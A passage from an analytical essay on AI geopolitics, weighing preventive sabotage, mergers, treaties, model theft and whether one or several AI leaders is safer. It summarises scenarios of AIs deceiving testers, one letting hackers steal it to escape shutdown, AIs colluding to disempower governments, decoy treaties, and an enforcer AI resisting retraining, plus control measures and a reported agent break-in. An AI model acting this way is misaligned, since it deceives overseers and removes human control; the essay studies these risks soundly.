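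In Fearon's earlier condition, the cost of war is a fixed amount, c. The declining country attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising country's chances of winning now and later, and δ is the weight both countries give the next period relative to the present one.

The speed of takeoff matters, even though it has no effect in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. If the shift of 0.4 came in ten steps of 0.04, with a new round of bargaining after each, Powell's condition would not hold at any step, because 0.04 × 0.8 is only 0.032. The rising country could make concessions along the way, but a sudden takeoff might not leave time for them.

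How much the fighting would destroy matters just as much. If war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, Δ would have to be greater than 1 to justify attacking, and a change in probability can't be that large. In this simple model, it is therefore never rational to start an all-out nuclear war to stop a rival's AI. But if an attack would destroy only 1 percent, a shift of just over one percentage point would be enough to justify it. Governments that fear a rival's takeoff should therefore be far more tempted by sabotage than by war. The model exaggerates the benefits of sabotage, though, because it assumes that fighting settles the dispute for good, but in reality a damaged AI project can start again.

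Real governments may also act on mistaken beliefs. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller warns that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

History suggests that a coming shift in power makes war more likely but seldom causes one by itself. German leaders before 1914 feared Russia's growing strength. Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war but doubts that it was enough to cause one. For AI, Patell and Guest report that estimates of the risk of war vary dramatically. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash instead set out the variables that affect this risk. They consider that states might fight either to secure the advantages of AI for themselves or to deny them to rivals.

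### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect countries to respond to any bid for AI dominance with sabotage. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which a country that strikes first can expect to be destroyed in return. They argue that a rival's race to superintelligence threatens other countries' survival because the rival could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and impose its will on everyone else. They conclude that other countries will disable the project before it gets that far, and that a government that understands this won't try to gain dominance.

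The countermeasures escalate, starting with spying to find out what a project is doing. Insiders or hackers can then secretly tamper with its training data or models, much as the Stuxnet computer worm targeted Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, missile strikes on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

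They consider this standoff the default, because AI projects are hard to protect. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and building them deep underground would take three to five times as long.

If the standoff held, it would probably keep the world multipolar among states during the crucial period, since any state that got too far ahead would lose its lead to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think it could also postpone superintelligence. But they don't expect it to last for decades, and they think that to maintain it, governments should make clear what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody mistakes an ordinary AI service for a bid for dominance.

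Rivals would have serious difficulty knowing when to act. In the earlier example of a sudden speed-up, the leader's AI went from twice to about six times as capable as its rivals' in two months, and outsiders might have seen nothing unusual. A government that waits for proof may be too late, but acting on suspicion could mean attacking a harmless project.

Secret sabotage is also hard to use as a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a country that blames a failure on bad luck has no reason to give up, and one that wrongly suspects sabotage may retaliate. Mueller points out that secrecy also makes attacks harder to deter, because a country can't credibly threaten to punish attackers it can't identify.

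It is also unclear whether both sides reason as the theory requires. The first premise IAPS examines is that China expects to be almost powerless if Americans control superintelligence. If China's leaders don't believe this, they have much less reason to risk a conflict. And if American companies make the decisions, a threat against the United States may not influence the people racing to build superintelligence.

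Some critics object to the whole approach of threatening preventive war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend that the United States become better able to withstand whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

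To remove the motive for an attack, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could demonstrate that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten other countries' survival. Fearon's argument gives rivals reason to doubt such a promise, and powerful AI makes it even harder to believe. A country that dominates the world might care little about the loss of reputation that restrains countries today. New leaders could also take over, or the prospect of so much power could change the current leaders' intentions.

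Promises are least convincing when everyone is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage. If rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, or expect to catch up later, modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack. Measures that made it physically difficult to threaten other countries would be more convincing than promises, but some depend on technology that does not exist yet.

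### When would states prefer to pause?

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would prohibit and nobody could verify compliance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a pause could still be in each state's own interest.

In this model, each of two states chooses to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of building superintelligence first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. Each state values its own safe win at 1 and its rival's at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by C. The chance of winning also depends on how far ahead one state is and on how uncertain the technology is (σ).

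Suppose the two states are equal, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty (σ = 0.1). Their formulas then give three cases:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

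If the loser would keep some of the benefits (W = 0.7), the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A pause is therefore easier to agree on when victory would be less decisive.

A lead can make it harder for both states to pause. Suppose C is 2 and one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both race or both pause. The leader now prefers to pause even if its rival races. The rival prefers to race, because this increases its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". A cautious leader could lose its lead this way, even though two equal states with the same fear of catastrophe could both have paused.

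The word "pause" is a little misleading, because a state that pauses in this model can still win. The formulas fit a slower, safer race better than they fit a complete ban. They also leave out sabotage and allow each state only one decision.

The result depends most on how much governments fear losing control of AI. Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, opinion polls and AI safety summits as signs that this fear is growing, but none of these shows that American or Chinese leaders would put C above the threshold. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding AI's accumulating risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

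### Could a decisive advantage go unused?

Discussing Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, one reader suggested that a slow takeoff could give several AIs a decisive advantage at different times, but that each might not use it because it was unsure of success. The reader also thought that two AIs could have such an advantage at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union both had enough nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Kokotajlo liked this idea. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, by contrast, expects those who hold a decisive advantage to entrench themselves.

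Two rivals could each be able to dominate the other if victory went to whoever struck first, although nuclear weapons did not enable either superpower to rule the other. Fearon compares countries facing such a first-strike advantage to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other not to. Fearon doubts that this logic often causes wars by itself, since Europe's powers had the same weapons before July 1914 and were at peace.

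Uncertainty is a good reason for a leader to wait. If it needs a 95 percent chance of success to justify an attack and thinks its chance is 80 percent, it should hold back. The reader also showed how easily people can overestimate an advantage. Kokotajlo had guessed that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910. The reader replied that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel, because its reserves were too small and the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied the rest. Kokotajlo accepted that this might be right.

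However, a leader whose rivals are catching up is like Fearon's declining country. If it doesn't attack now, it may never have such a good chance again. The United States had the same reason to attack while it had a nuclear monopoly, but Winter-Levy explains that American leaders didn't expect the public to tolerate a preemptive strike and didn't want to start another war. An AI acting for itself might not share either concern.

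A long series of such advantages would be dangerous even if each holder would probably not use its own. If five actors held one in turn, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of not using it, the chance that none would use it would be only about 33 percent.

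## How else could many powers become one, or one become many?

Several powers can become one without any of them attacking another. A government can merge its country's AI companies, or two AIs can agree to act as one. A leader can also lose its lead without a fight if thieves copy its models or it decides to share them. Some of these transitions would probably happen while people can still influence the outcome and others only afterwards, so they don't all matter equally for the crucial period.

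### Governments that merge AI companies

In "slowdown," one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the leading American company shuts down its best AI because it is misaligned, and China starts to catch up. The president then uses the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government powers over private industry, to close the AI projects of the next five American companies. The leader gets most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent.

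A merger like this speeds up research more if AI already does most of it. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, 2.5 times as many chips make progress about 1.5 times as fast if research labour stays the same. If AI does all the research, the extra chips can also run 2.5 times as many AI researchers, so progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. Governments will therefore be most tempted to merge projects late in the race, perhaps shortly before the point of no return.

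The merger in the scenario succeeds partly because the companies' leaders agree to it. They don't sue, they accept token payments for their chips, and they get positions in the merged project. Real executives and shareholders might cooperate much less, and a long court case could outlast the crucial period.

American politicians were openly discussing government control by 2026. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that any full takeover in either country will depend on how each government sees the risks and on sudden leaps in AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, claimed he had been warning other technology bosses for six months that "we're going to be nationalized".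 *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, warned against nationalization.

In June 2026 Donald Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Owning shares in all three would not reduce the number of competing projects unless the government made the companies pool their chips and models. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* goes further and proposes turning the companies into national laboratories if they fail financially. One reason it gives for expecting them to struggle is that Chinese and open-source rivals are only a few months behind and give similar models away. If so, nationalising the American companies would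 still leave strong competitors abroad.

A merger can also favour companies that are behind. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a scenario from early 2026, changes *AI 2027* by giving the leading company two American rivals that are only a month behind. The two rivals merge to catch up. The leader's AI then turns out to be untrustworthy, and the president forces the leader to sell most of its computing power to the merged company.

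In both scenarios, China still has its own project after the mergers. So when a government merges its companies, the likely result is a race between two states. The world becomes unipolar only if the merged project then leaves the other country far behind.

### Treaties that pool development

States could also merge their projects by agreement. In one story in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development into a single complex of data centres, with inspections to check for cheating, and build a superintelligence that serves all their governments. In another, they catch one country running a secret project and threaten it until it joins a shared one. The essay counts both as multipolar, because no country can dominate the rest. But there would be only one AI project, and if no country could leave it, Bostrom would call the arrangement a singleton.

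Not every treaty reduces the number of projects. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, with several companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely". Such a treaty could keep the world multipolar by stopping anyone from pulling ahead.

Cheating is the main obstacle to an agreement. According to *AI 2027*, the simplest agreement to verify is one in which both countries switch off their AI chips and let inspectors check. A country that hid 5 percent of its chips could do research only about 5 percent as fast as before. Ten years of cheating would gain it about six months of progress at the old speed. That is a small gain for the risk, but a six-month lead could be decisive if research later sped up.

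The alternative is to attach tamper-resistant devices that report what each chip is doing, so that permitted research can continue. A small hidden data centre would then fall behind the large monitored ones, even if the monitored ones ran safer and less capable AIs. In the scenario, engineers think this would work, but neither government is convinced or wants to look as if it is giving in, so both do nothing.

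Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adds that even if governments used reliable lie detectors on each other's officials, a leader could order subordinates to cheat and then have the memory of giving the order erased. This might be easier for AIs than for people.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives are feasible only if people make them before the intelligence explosion. A government that doesn't know who will win has a good reason to insure itself against losing, but that reason disappears once it is clearly ahead. Some demand for a deal already exists. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly think they can't safely slow down on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

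### Capture of a state from within

A small group could also use AI to take over its own state. *AI 2027* describes two ways this could happen. A few executives and security staff at an AI company could secretly make its AI loyal to themselves and have it build later AIs with the same loyalty, until those AIs ran much of the government and the army. Or a president could openly claim command of the AI, then order it to make its successors loyal to the president personally.

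Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI could do their jobs. Bostrom describes a suggestion by the researcher Carl Shulman that a state could copy one carefully vetted digital mind billions of times to staff its army, police and bureaucracy. The state could replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, so that none had time to change its views.

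When a small group captures a state, the number of states stays the same, but fewer people, perhaps only a handful, can give orders. If the state is already far ahead of all others, those few people control the leading power in a unipolar world. If it isn't, the world remains multipolar, although the state's own citizens may have passed their point of no return. The plotters couldn't finally seize power until AI could replace soldiers and officials, but they would need to plant the secret loyalties earlier. The decisive step might therefore come months or years before anyone noticed a coup.

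In the slowdown ending, several things hold would-be plotters back. They worry that their allies or the AIs will betray them. The AI reasons in readable English, which makes a secret loyalty hard to hide. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials must approve any change to the AI's goals, and each member can read the others' conversations with the AI. These safeguards protect the members from each other, but a united committee could still take over the country, and the scenario leaves open whether it does.

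An AI could capture a state as well. In the scenario's "race" ending, an AI called Agent-5 gains control of American politics by giving excellent advice and trading favours, and rarely needs to break any rules. According to the scenario, December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. China still had its own AI project then, so by this account the crucial period ended with two rival powers.

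### AIs that merge

In both endings of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese superintelligences make a deal instead of fighting. Two states might fail to reach such a deal because neither could trust the other to keep it. The AIs avoid this problem by designing a joint successor, Consensus-1, whose overriding goal is to enforce the deal, and chips that can run nothing else. Both countries replace their old chips at the same rate, so neither gains by backing out halfway. Once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a country that wanted to attack would first have to win a civil war against its own AIs, so the deal can hold even if some old chips are never found.

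AIs might also merge their goals directly. *Paths to singleton*, an essay from 2016, suggests that if a weaker AI holds 30 percent of a pair's combined resources, the stronger one could absorb it peacefully by changing its own goals so that it spends up to 30 percent of the total on what the weaker AI wanted. In the comments, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked whether a world whose members cooperate well enough to act as one counts as a singleton. The author conceded that the line is "a bit blurry" and suggested another arrangement, in which AIs design an oversight system that can take control of any of them, but only to enforce their agreement. If no member can leave and act against the others, it is reasonable to count the group as one actor.

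In the race ending, the AIs agree to help each other against the humans in 2028 and create Consensus-1 in 2029, well after people have lost control. In the slowdown ending, the AIs make their deal in July 2028. The American AI reports it truthfully to the White House, which accepts it, while the Chinese AI tells its government only about a decoy treaty. The deal therefore leaves American leaders with considerable influence, while China's leaders lose theirs without knowing it.

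A merger could come earlier still. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the leading American AI expects its owners to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. In October 2027 that copy and the leading Chinese AI merge inside the Chinese company without either government realising. People still have time to act, but they are mistaken about who the powers are.

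Bargaining could still fail. Bostrom imagines an AI that irreversibly commits itself to rejecting any deal that gives it less than 99 percent of the gains. Its rival would then have to accept 1 percent or get nothing, unless it had already committed itself to refusing unfair offers. If both made such commitments, there would be no deal. The AIs would also need to inspect each other's designs and have real control over the chips they are promising to replace. Developers who kept those powers for themselves could probably prevent a merger. Nobody has tested whether two advanced AIs could bind each other as firmly as the scenario assumes.

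### A second transition

Bostrom points out that even if several powers reach superintelligence, one of them might still gain a decisive advantage later. Suppose two projects are three days apart, and takeoff is gradual enough that the leader doesn't gain such an advantage during it. Both become superintelligent and start working towards another major technology, such as a fundamentally better kind of AI or advanced nanotechnology. If AI now does research 1,000 times as fast as people do, a three-day lead equals about eight years of human research, and the leader could have the new technology ready for use before its rival can respond.

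The argument fails if spying and leaks speed up as much as research does, because the rival would then get the technology correspondingly sooner. For the argument to hold, the new technology would also have to bring an improvement that is sudden even by the standards of a world where everything is already moving very fast.

Bostrom thinks the holder of such an advantage would be more likely to use it than the holder of an earlier one. The later holder would have superintelligent advice about its options and less to fear from retaliation. If a counterattack destroyed nine-tenths of a population of digital minds, the survivors could restore the rest from backups.

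Such a transition would normally come too late to affect the crucial period, since superintelligent AIs would already be making the important decisions, unless the first superintelligences obey people. Those people could still lose influence, and a forecaster who uses the broader definition of the crucial period, which includes the approach to every potential point of no return, would have to include this transition.

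Weaker powers could try to prevent a second transition by sharing their discoveries, so that together they advance faster than any project working alone. They could also sabotage a project that was getting too far ahead, though *Paths to singleton* points out that they would have to notice its lead early enough. A commenter in the reading group's *Superintelligence 17* proposed a bleaker safeguard, in which digital populations grow until nobody has spare capital to pay for the research.

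### How a leader's models and ideas get out

Theft is the fastest way for one power to become several. The thieves in *AI 2027* copy an entire frontier model by taking 100 gigabytes from each of 25 servers, in less than five minutes per server, but they can't copy the chips. Suppose a rival with a fifth of the leader's chips steals the leader's newest model, so the two are level that day. The leader's AI then doubles in capability every month, while the rival progresses at a fifth of that speed because it has fewer chips. Three months later, the leader's AI is about five times as capable as the rival's. To keep the world multipolar through the crucial period, thieves would have to steal models repeatedly or succeed very close to the end of that period.

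Staff who change jobs take ideas with them, though usually not models. Rivals can also learn a lot just from knowing that something works. *Paths to singleton* argues that research into methods known to be effective can be faster than the leader's search through unknown possibilities. Both effects may weaken once AI does most of the research, because AIs don't take jobs elsewhere and a company can keep their results on its own computers. Rivals may still make similar discoveries independently, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they found similar kinds of weakness in cryptography, but only if their AI is already good enough.

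Publishing a model's weights spreads capability most widely, but it doesn't by itself create new powers. A delivery company that runs a Chinese open-weight model still depends on Chinese developers for the next version. To become a power, it would need the chips and researchers to improve the model on its own. Open weights are more useful to groups that already have chips and researchers, such as smaller AI companies and governments with their own data centres.

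Developers may also stop releasing new open models. A government that thought a model would be decisive could forbid its developer to publish it, and a company about to take the lead might prefer to keep its best model to itself.

### Splits and voluntary sharing

A winning project might break up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes that it is unclear whether a state that won the race would stay internally stable. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee running the merged project might split into two factions. Neither would then have the AIs entirely on its side, and Congress could regain some influence. But a split produces separate powers only if each side gets a copy of the model and enough chips to run it. Copying the model is easy, so whoever controls the data centres would probably prevail.

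The AIs inside a project could also stop acting as one. In the slowdown ending, half a million copies of the misaligned AI coordinate through a shared memory. When the company locks that memory, the copies have to message each other in English, which staff can check with help from weaker AIs. Researchers then question copies in isolation, and the copies contradict each other. The copies can no longer plan together, though they don't become rival powers, because they have the same aims and no chips of their own. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* suggested creating many near-superintelligent AIs, in the hope that living among equals would teach them tolerance, including towards people.

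The leader might also choose to share its power. In one story in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a country with a decisive strategic advantage uses its superintelligence to give all humans a roughly equal say in the future. Aschenbrenner's proposal, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, would instead leave the world with one dominant power. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, and they would accept limits on who can have the technology.

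Leaders would most likely share power only after they felt secure, and by then everyone else's influence would depend on their goodwill. They may also have personal reasons to refuse. Some members of the committee in *AI 2027* might fear that if they gave up control, superintelligent investigators would uncover crimes they committed while gaining power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends acting before any leader is in a position to choose whether to share power, by spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many groups.

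### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. American leaders rejected preventive war, but they tried to exchange their monopoly for a treaty and also tried to prolong the monopoly. Both attempts failed.

The Baruch Plan, a treaty proposed in 1946, would have put nuclear technology under an international body linked to the United Nations. Dialogue Review explains that the plan collapsed when Stalin recognised that the United States and its allies could easily outvote the Soviet side, which would have secured American dominance for a generation. For the same reason, a weaker country has little incentive to join a shared AI project unless it gets a veto or some physical control over the chips.

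American secrecy didn't work for long either. A 1946 law stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. But Soviet spies had already passed on important details of the bomb's design, and the British had learned enough to test their own bomb in 1952. The monopoly ended through theft, independent work and the knowledge that British scientists took home, without a war or any American decision to share.

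An AI lead may not end the way the American nuclear monopoly did. The United States improved its weapons during its four years as the only nuclear power, but the first Soviet bomb could still destroy a city. If the leader's AI is improving itself, which a bomb can't do, a rival that builds what the leader had four years earlier may be unable to threaten the leader.

Other differences make an AI lead more fragile. After its spies obtained the bomb design, the Soviet Union still needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas a rival with enough chips could run a stolen model almost at once. Theft would also be harder to detect. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test within days, but copying a model would leave no comparable physical trace.

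There might also be much less time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the history of the last century happening ten times as fast, with only about three months between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima. At that speed, the American nuclear monopoly would have lasted about five months, and diplomats would have had roughly three weeks to negotiate over the Baruch Plan, with institutions that worked no faster than before.

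Finally, humans chose to hold back, and an AI less afraid to gamble might choose differently. The American example is more relevant to a government that controls its AI than to an AI acting for itself.

### Which transitions can people undo?

*Paths to singleton* argues that several powers can become a singleton and that this change is permanent, because a singleton would have the motive and the ability to stop any rival from arising. That claim may be too strong for a singleton made up of people who can quarrel, and it doesn't apply to a leader that is merely well ahead of its rivals. How easily people can reverse a transition depends mainly on who would have to agree to the reversal and whether anyone could force them to.

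A government can break up a merged project as long as its courts and legislature still work. The United States, for example, took over its railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in 1920. Breaking up an AI project could leave the companies more evenly matched than before the merger, since each could keep a copy of the best model and all the shared research. But officials who had come to depend on the merged project, or who were using it to stay in power, would have strong reasons to delay.

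A leader can't take back model weights once they have been published or stolen, but the models go out of date within months, so their effect on the balance of power can disappear. If the leader then stops publishing and improves its security, the world can become unipolar again even though everyone keeps their old copies. Shared computing power lasts longer, and a leader that has handed over chips in other countries may be unable to take them back without a conflict.

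A treaty between governments is reversible if a country can leave and resume its own research. It stops being reversible when enforcement passes to an AI like Consensus-1, which prioritizes the treaty over any later order or attempt to retrain it. In the slowdown ending, replacing the chips takes several months, after which neither government can withdraw.

Capture by a small group is probably the hardest transition to undo from within. Dictators have always depended on people who could desert them, but a ruler with a loyal AI army and civil service would not. Other countries might force a change, but only if they were strong enough to resist that army. The chance of reversing a capture therefore depends on whether the rest of the world is still multipolar when the capture happens.

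## Is it safer to have one leader or several, and when?

Governments and companies can influence how many projects stay near the frontier of AI capability by merging them, sharing models or guarding secrets, so it matters which number is safer. The arguments for one leader and for several mostly concern different dangers. Those dangers arise at different times, so the safer number may change from one year to another.

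### One aligned AI in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to argue for several leaders. Suppose each new superintelligence has a one in ten chance of being aligned with human values. If one of them defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of them survives, about a tenth will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer with those advocates than if everything depended on whether one AI was aligned. Even if most of the AIs were misaligned, people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

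Whether several projects are safer than one depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to protect people. Suppose each of the three projects in the earlier example builds one superintelligence, with a 10 percent chance of alignment. The chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. If one is enough to protect everybody, three projects are much safer than one. If it takes two, the chance falls to 2.8 percent. And if a single misaligned AI could kill everyone, all three would have to be aligned, and the chance of that is 0.1 percent.

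With more AIs, the odds become more extreme. Out of 100 AIs, about ten will be aligned, give or take a few. If people need at least five aligned AIs, they have a 98 percent chance of getting them, but if they need twenty, the chance is about one in 500. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs is aligned, but the example doesn't show how many that would take.

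Their view of conflict suggests it might be large. They think AIs can probably prepare attacks faster than defences, at least when neither side has invested much. People are also easier targets than other AIs, because they need air and food and take years to recover from a disaster. An aligned minority might be able to defend itself but fail to defend people.

### When the AIs are not independent

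The example also assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. Cotra expects the AIs that run different countries' defences to be trained in broadly similar ways, and thinks this training could easily give them reasons to undermine human control. In an extreme case of the homogeneous takeoff described earlier, either all the AIs are aligned or none are, so the chance of a good outcome is 10 percent whether there is one AI or a thousand.

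The table shows some cases in between, assuming that there are twenty AIs and that one aligned AI is enough to protect people. The first column gives the probability that a single outcome decides alignment for all twenty, with a one in ten chance that they are aligned. Otherwise, each AI has a separate one in ten chance of being aligned. The last column gives the risk of a catastrophic war between the AIs that would make having twenty just as safe for people as having one.

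| Chance that all share one fate | Chance that at least one is aligned | Risk of war that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 89% |
| 50% | 49% | 80% |
| 80% | 26% | 61% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% |

On these generous assumptions, having several AIs helps even if their alignment is strongly correlated. But the benefit comes from differences in how developers train them, so a second company that copies the leader's methods adds very little.

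An aligned AI might also face all the others acting together. Cotra suggests that if the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals. Each would only have to prefer sharing the world with the other to leaving it under human control.

AIs would have to trust each other to take over jointly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that AIs could easily make deals, which would make a joint takeover less likely but a war more likely. They accept that a long, indecisive war between AIs could kill human bystanders even if many of the AIs were aligned. If such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single AI, though they still tentatively favour several. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI might cause suffering on a vast scale, has a research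 agenda that includes conflict between AIs as a main subject, along with polarity and transition scenarios.

### Power that nobody can check

Some reasons to want several leaders apply even if every AI does what its owner wants. Cotra describes a company whose AI is so far ahead that neither ordinary institutions nor other AIs can defend against it. Using Anthropic's Claude as an example, Cotra warns that we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". If that AI were loyal to the chief executive, police forces and armies that depended on it would in effect be full of double agents.

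The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists further dangers of a single dominant organisation: ruthless people would compete to run it, it could make its own values permanent, and attackers would have one obvious target. The essay also associates unipolar government with totalitarianism and genocide. But that evidence comes from sole rulers of individual countries, who still had foreign rivals, so it is weak evidence about a world where the dominant organisation has no rivals.

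The case for shared power becomes stronger as AI improves. A company that is far ahead but still needs human staff, paying customers and a friendly government can be stopped by any of them. Once its AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, perhaps only another project of similar strength could stop it.

The argument that AI gets more scrutiny with several developers than with one may weaken over time. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that a single organisation would probably spend less on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) than many organisations would combined, so an AI could deceive it more easily. Members of the public have often found faults that a developer's own testers missed. But they can only test models they can use, and Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make companies more secretive. Several companies that all hide their best models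 may get less outside scrutiny than one that has to let inspectors in.

### Less time for safety

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain how competition affects safety. In this model, a project is safe as long as its AI stays below the highest level of capability the project can handle safely. Safety research raises that limit, while other research makes the AI more capable. When the AI gets close to the limit, the project has to be able to stop making it more capable. Much safety research consists of tests for danger, which are of little use if competition keeps a company from acting on the results.

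Faster development also means that researchers learn less about safety at each level of capability. If development is twice as fast, they have only half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

With several projects, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues mention this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse. If each of three projects has an independent 10 percent chance of releasing an AI that it should have held back, the chance that at least one does so is 27 percent. The calculation is the same as for the three superintelligences above. Having more projects makes it more likely that at least one gets alignment right, but also that at least one gets it badly wrong. Which effect matters more depends on whether one good AI can protect people from a bad one.

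The danger continues after the first superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an early AI might be safe and a later, more powerful one might not. If each new generation carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the risk over ten generations would be about 40 percent. A single leader could decide to stop building new generations, whereas rivals would have to agree to stop.

### Pressure that nobody controls

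Competition can also take power away from people even if every AI obeys its owner. The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls this a multipolar failure. In one of Critch's stories, companies automate their management, and the most automated ones outcompete the rest. These companies trade more and more with each other, until the economy no longer serves people and nobody can stop it.

When competition drives the gradual handover of decisions discussed earlier, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it "gradual aligned AGI takeover". Alignment research can't prevent this by itself, because every AI already does what it is told. People would have to coordinate, for example by agreeing which decisions to keep for themselves.

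A single leader would face much less of this pressure, although its managers could still delegate too much out of convenience. The danger also grows with time. People have far fewer chances to lose control this way in a close race that ends in a settlement after three years than in an economy where automated companies compete forever.

### An early leader or a late winner

A clear leader first and shared power afterwards would be best. A clear leader has time to spare, which is most valuable while companies are building the first AIs they might be unable to control. Checks on power matter most later, once AI can replace soldiers and officials. The reverse order, a close race followed by one winner, looks like the worst.

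Suppose the leader of the three projects is six months ahead and finds that its newest AI deceives its testers. It can spend five months on the problem and still be first. Once its AI is reliable, it shares the technology, so no one can use it to rule the rest. Now suppose the three projects are two weeks apart and all find the same problem. A month's delay would put any of them last, so they all carry on. At one project, an AI that nobody had time to check takes over the research, and the project soon has such an enormous lead in capability that nobody can restrain it.

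Leopold Aschenbrenner made a version of the argument for an early leader in 2024. He argued that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for extra work on alignment, and could use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, reply that an American monopoly could help a dictator inside the United States, and that China might attack before the lead became decisive. They also doubt that the American government would use its lead for safety, since the Trump administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance but has shown little concern about alignment.

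The last objection seems the strongest. The United States has far more computing power than China and somewhat better models. Yet *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent treats the lead as something to protect, and a government that thinks this way might not slow down even if its lead were twice as large.

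Companies have occasionally slowed down without a comfortable lead, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause was short and followed an embarrassing incident, but it suggests that a close race leaves some room for caution.

The favourable sequence requires the leader to use its lead to work on safety, keep that lead despite theft and sabotage, and then give up power. If each step had an even chance of succeeding, the whole sequence would have a one in eight chance. Partial success might not help much. A leader that was careful but refused to share would have a safe AI and unchecked power, and one that shared without being careful would spread an unsafe AI.

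An agreement that rivals can enforce may be a better way to get the extra time than a lead. A lead provides time only by reducing the pressure from rivals, and an agreement would do the same even for projects that are exactly level. Most of the slowdown proposals of 2026 are attempts at such an agreement.

### Slowing down together

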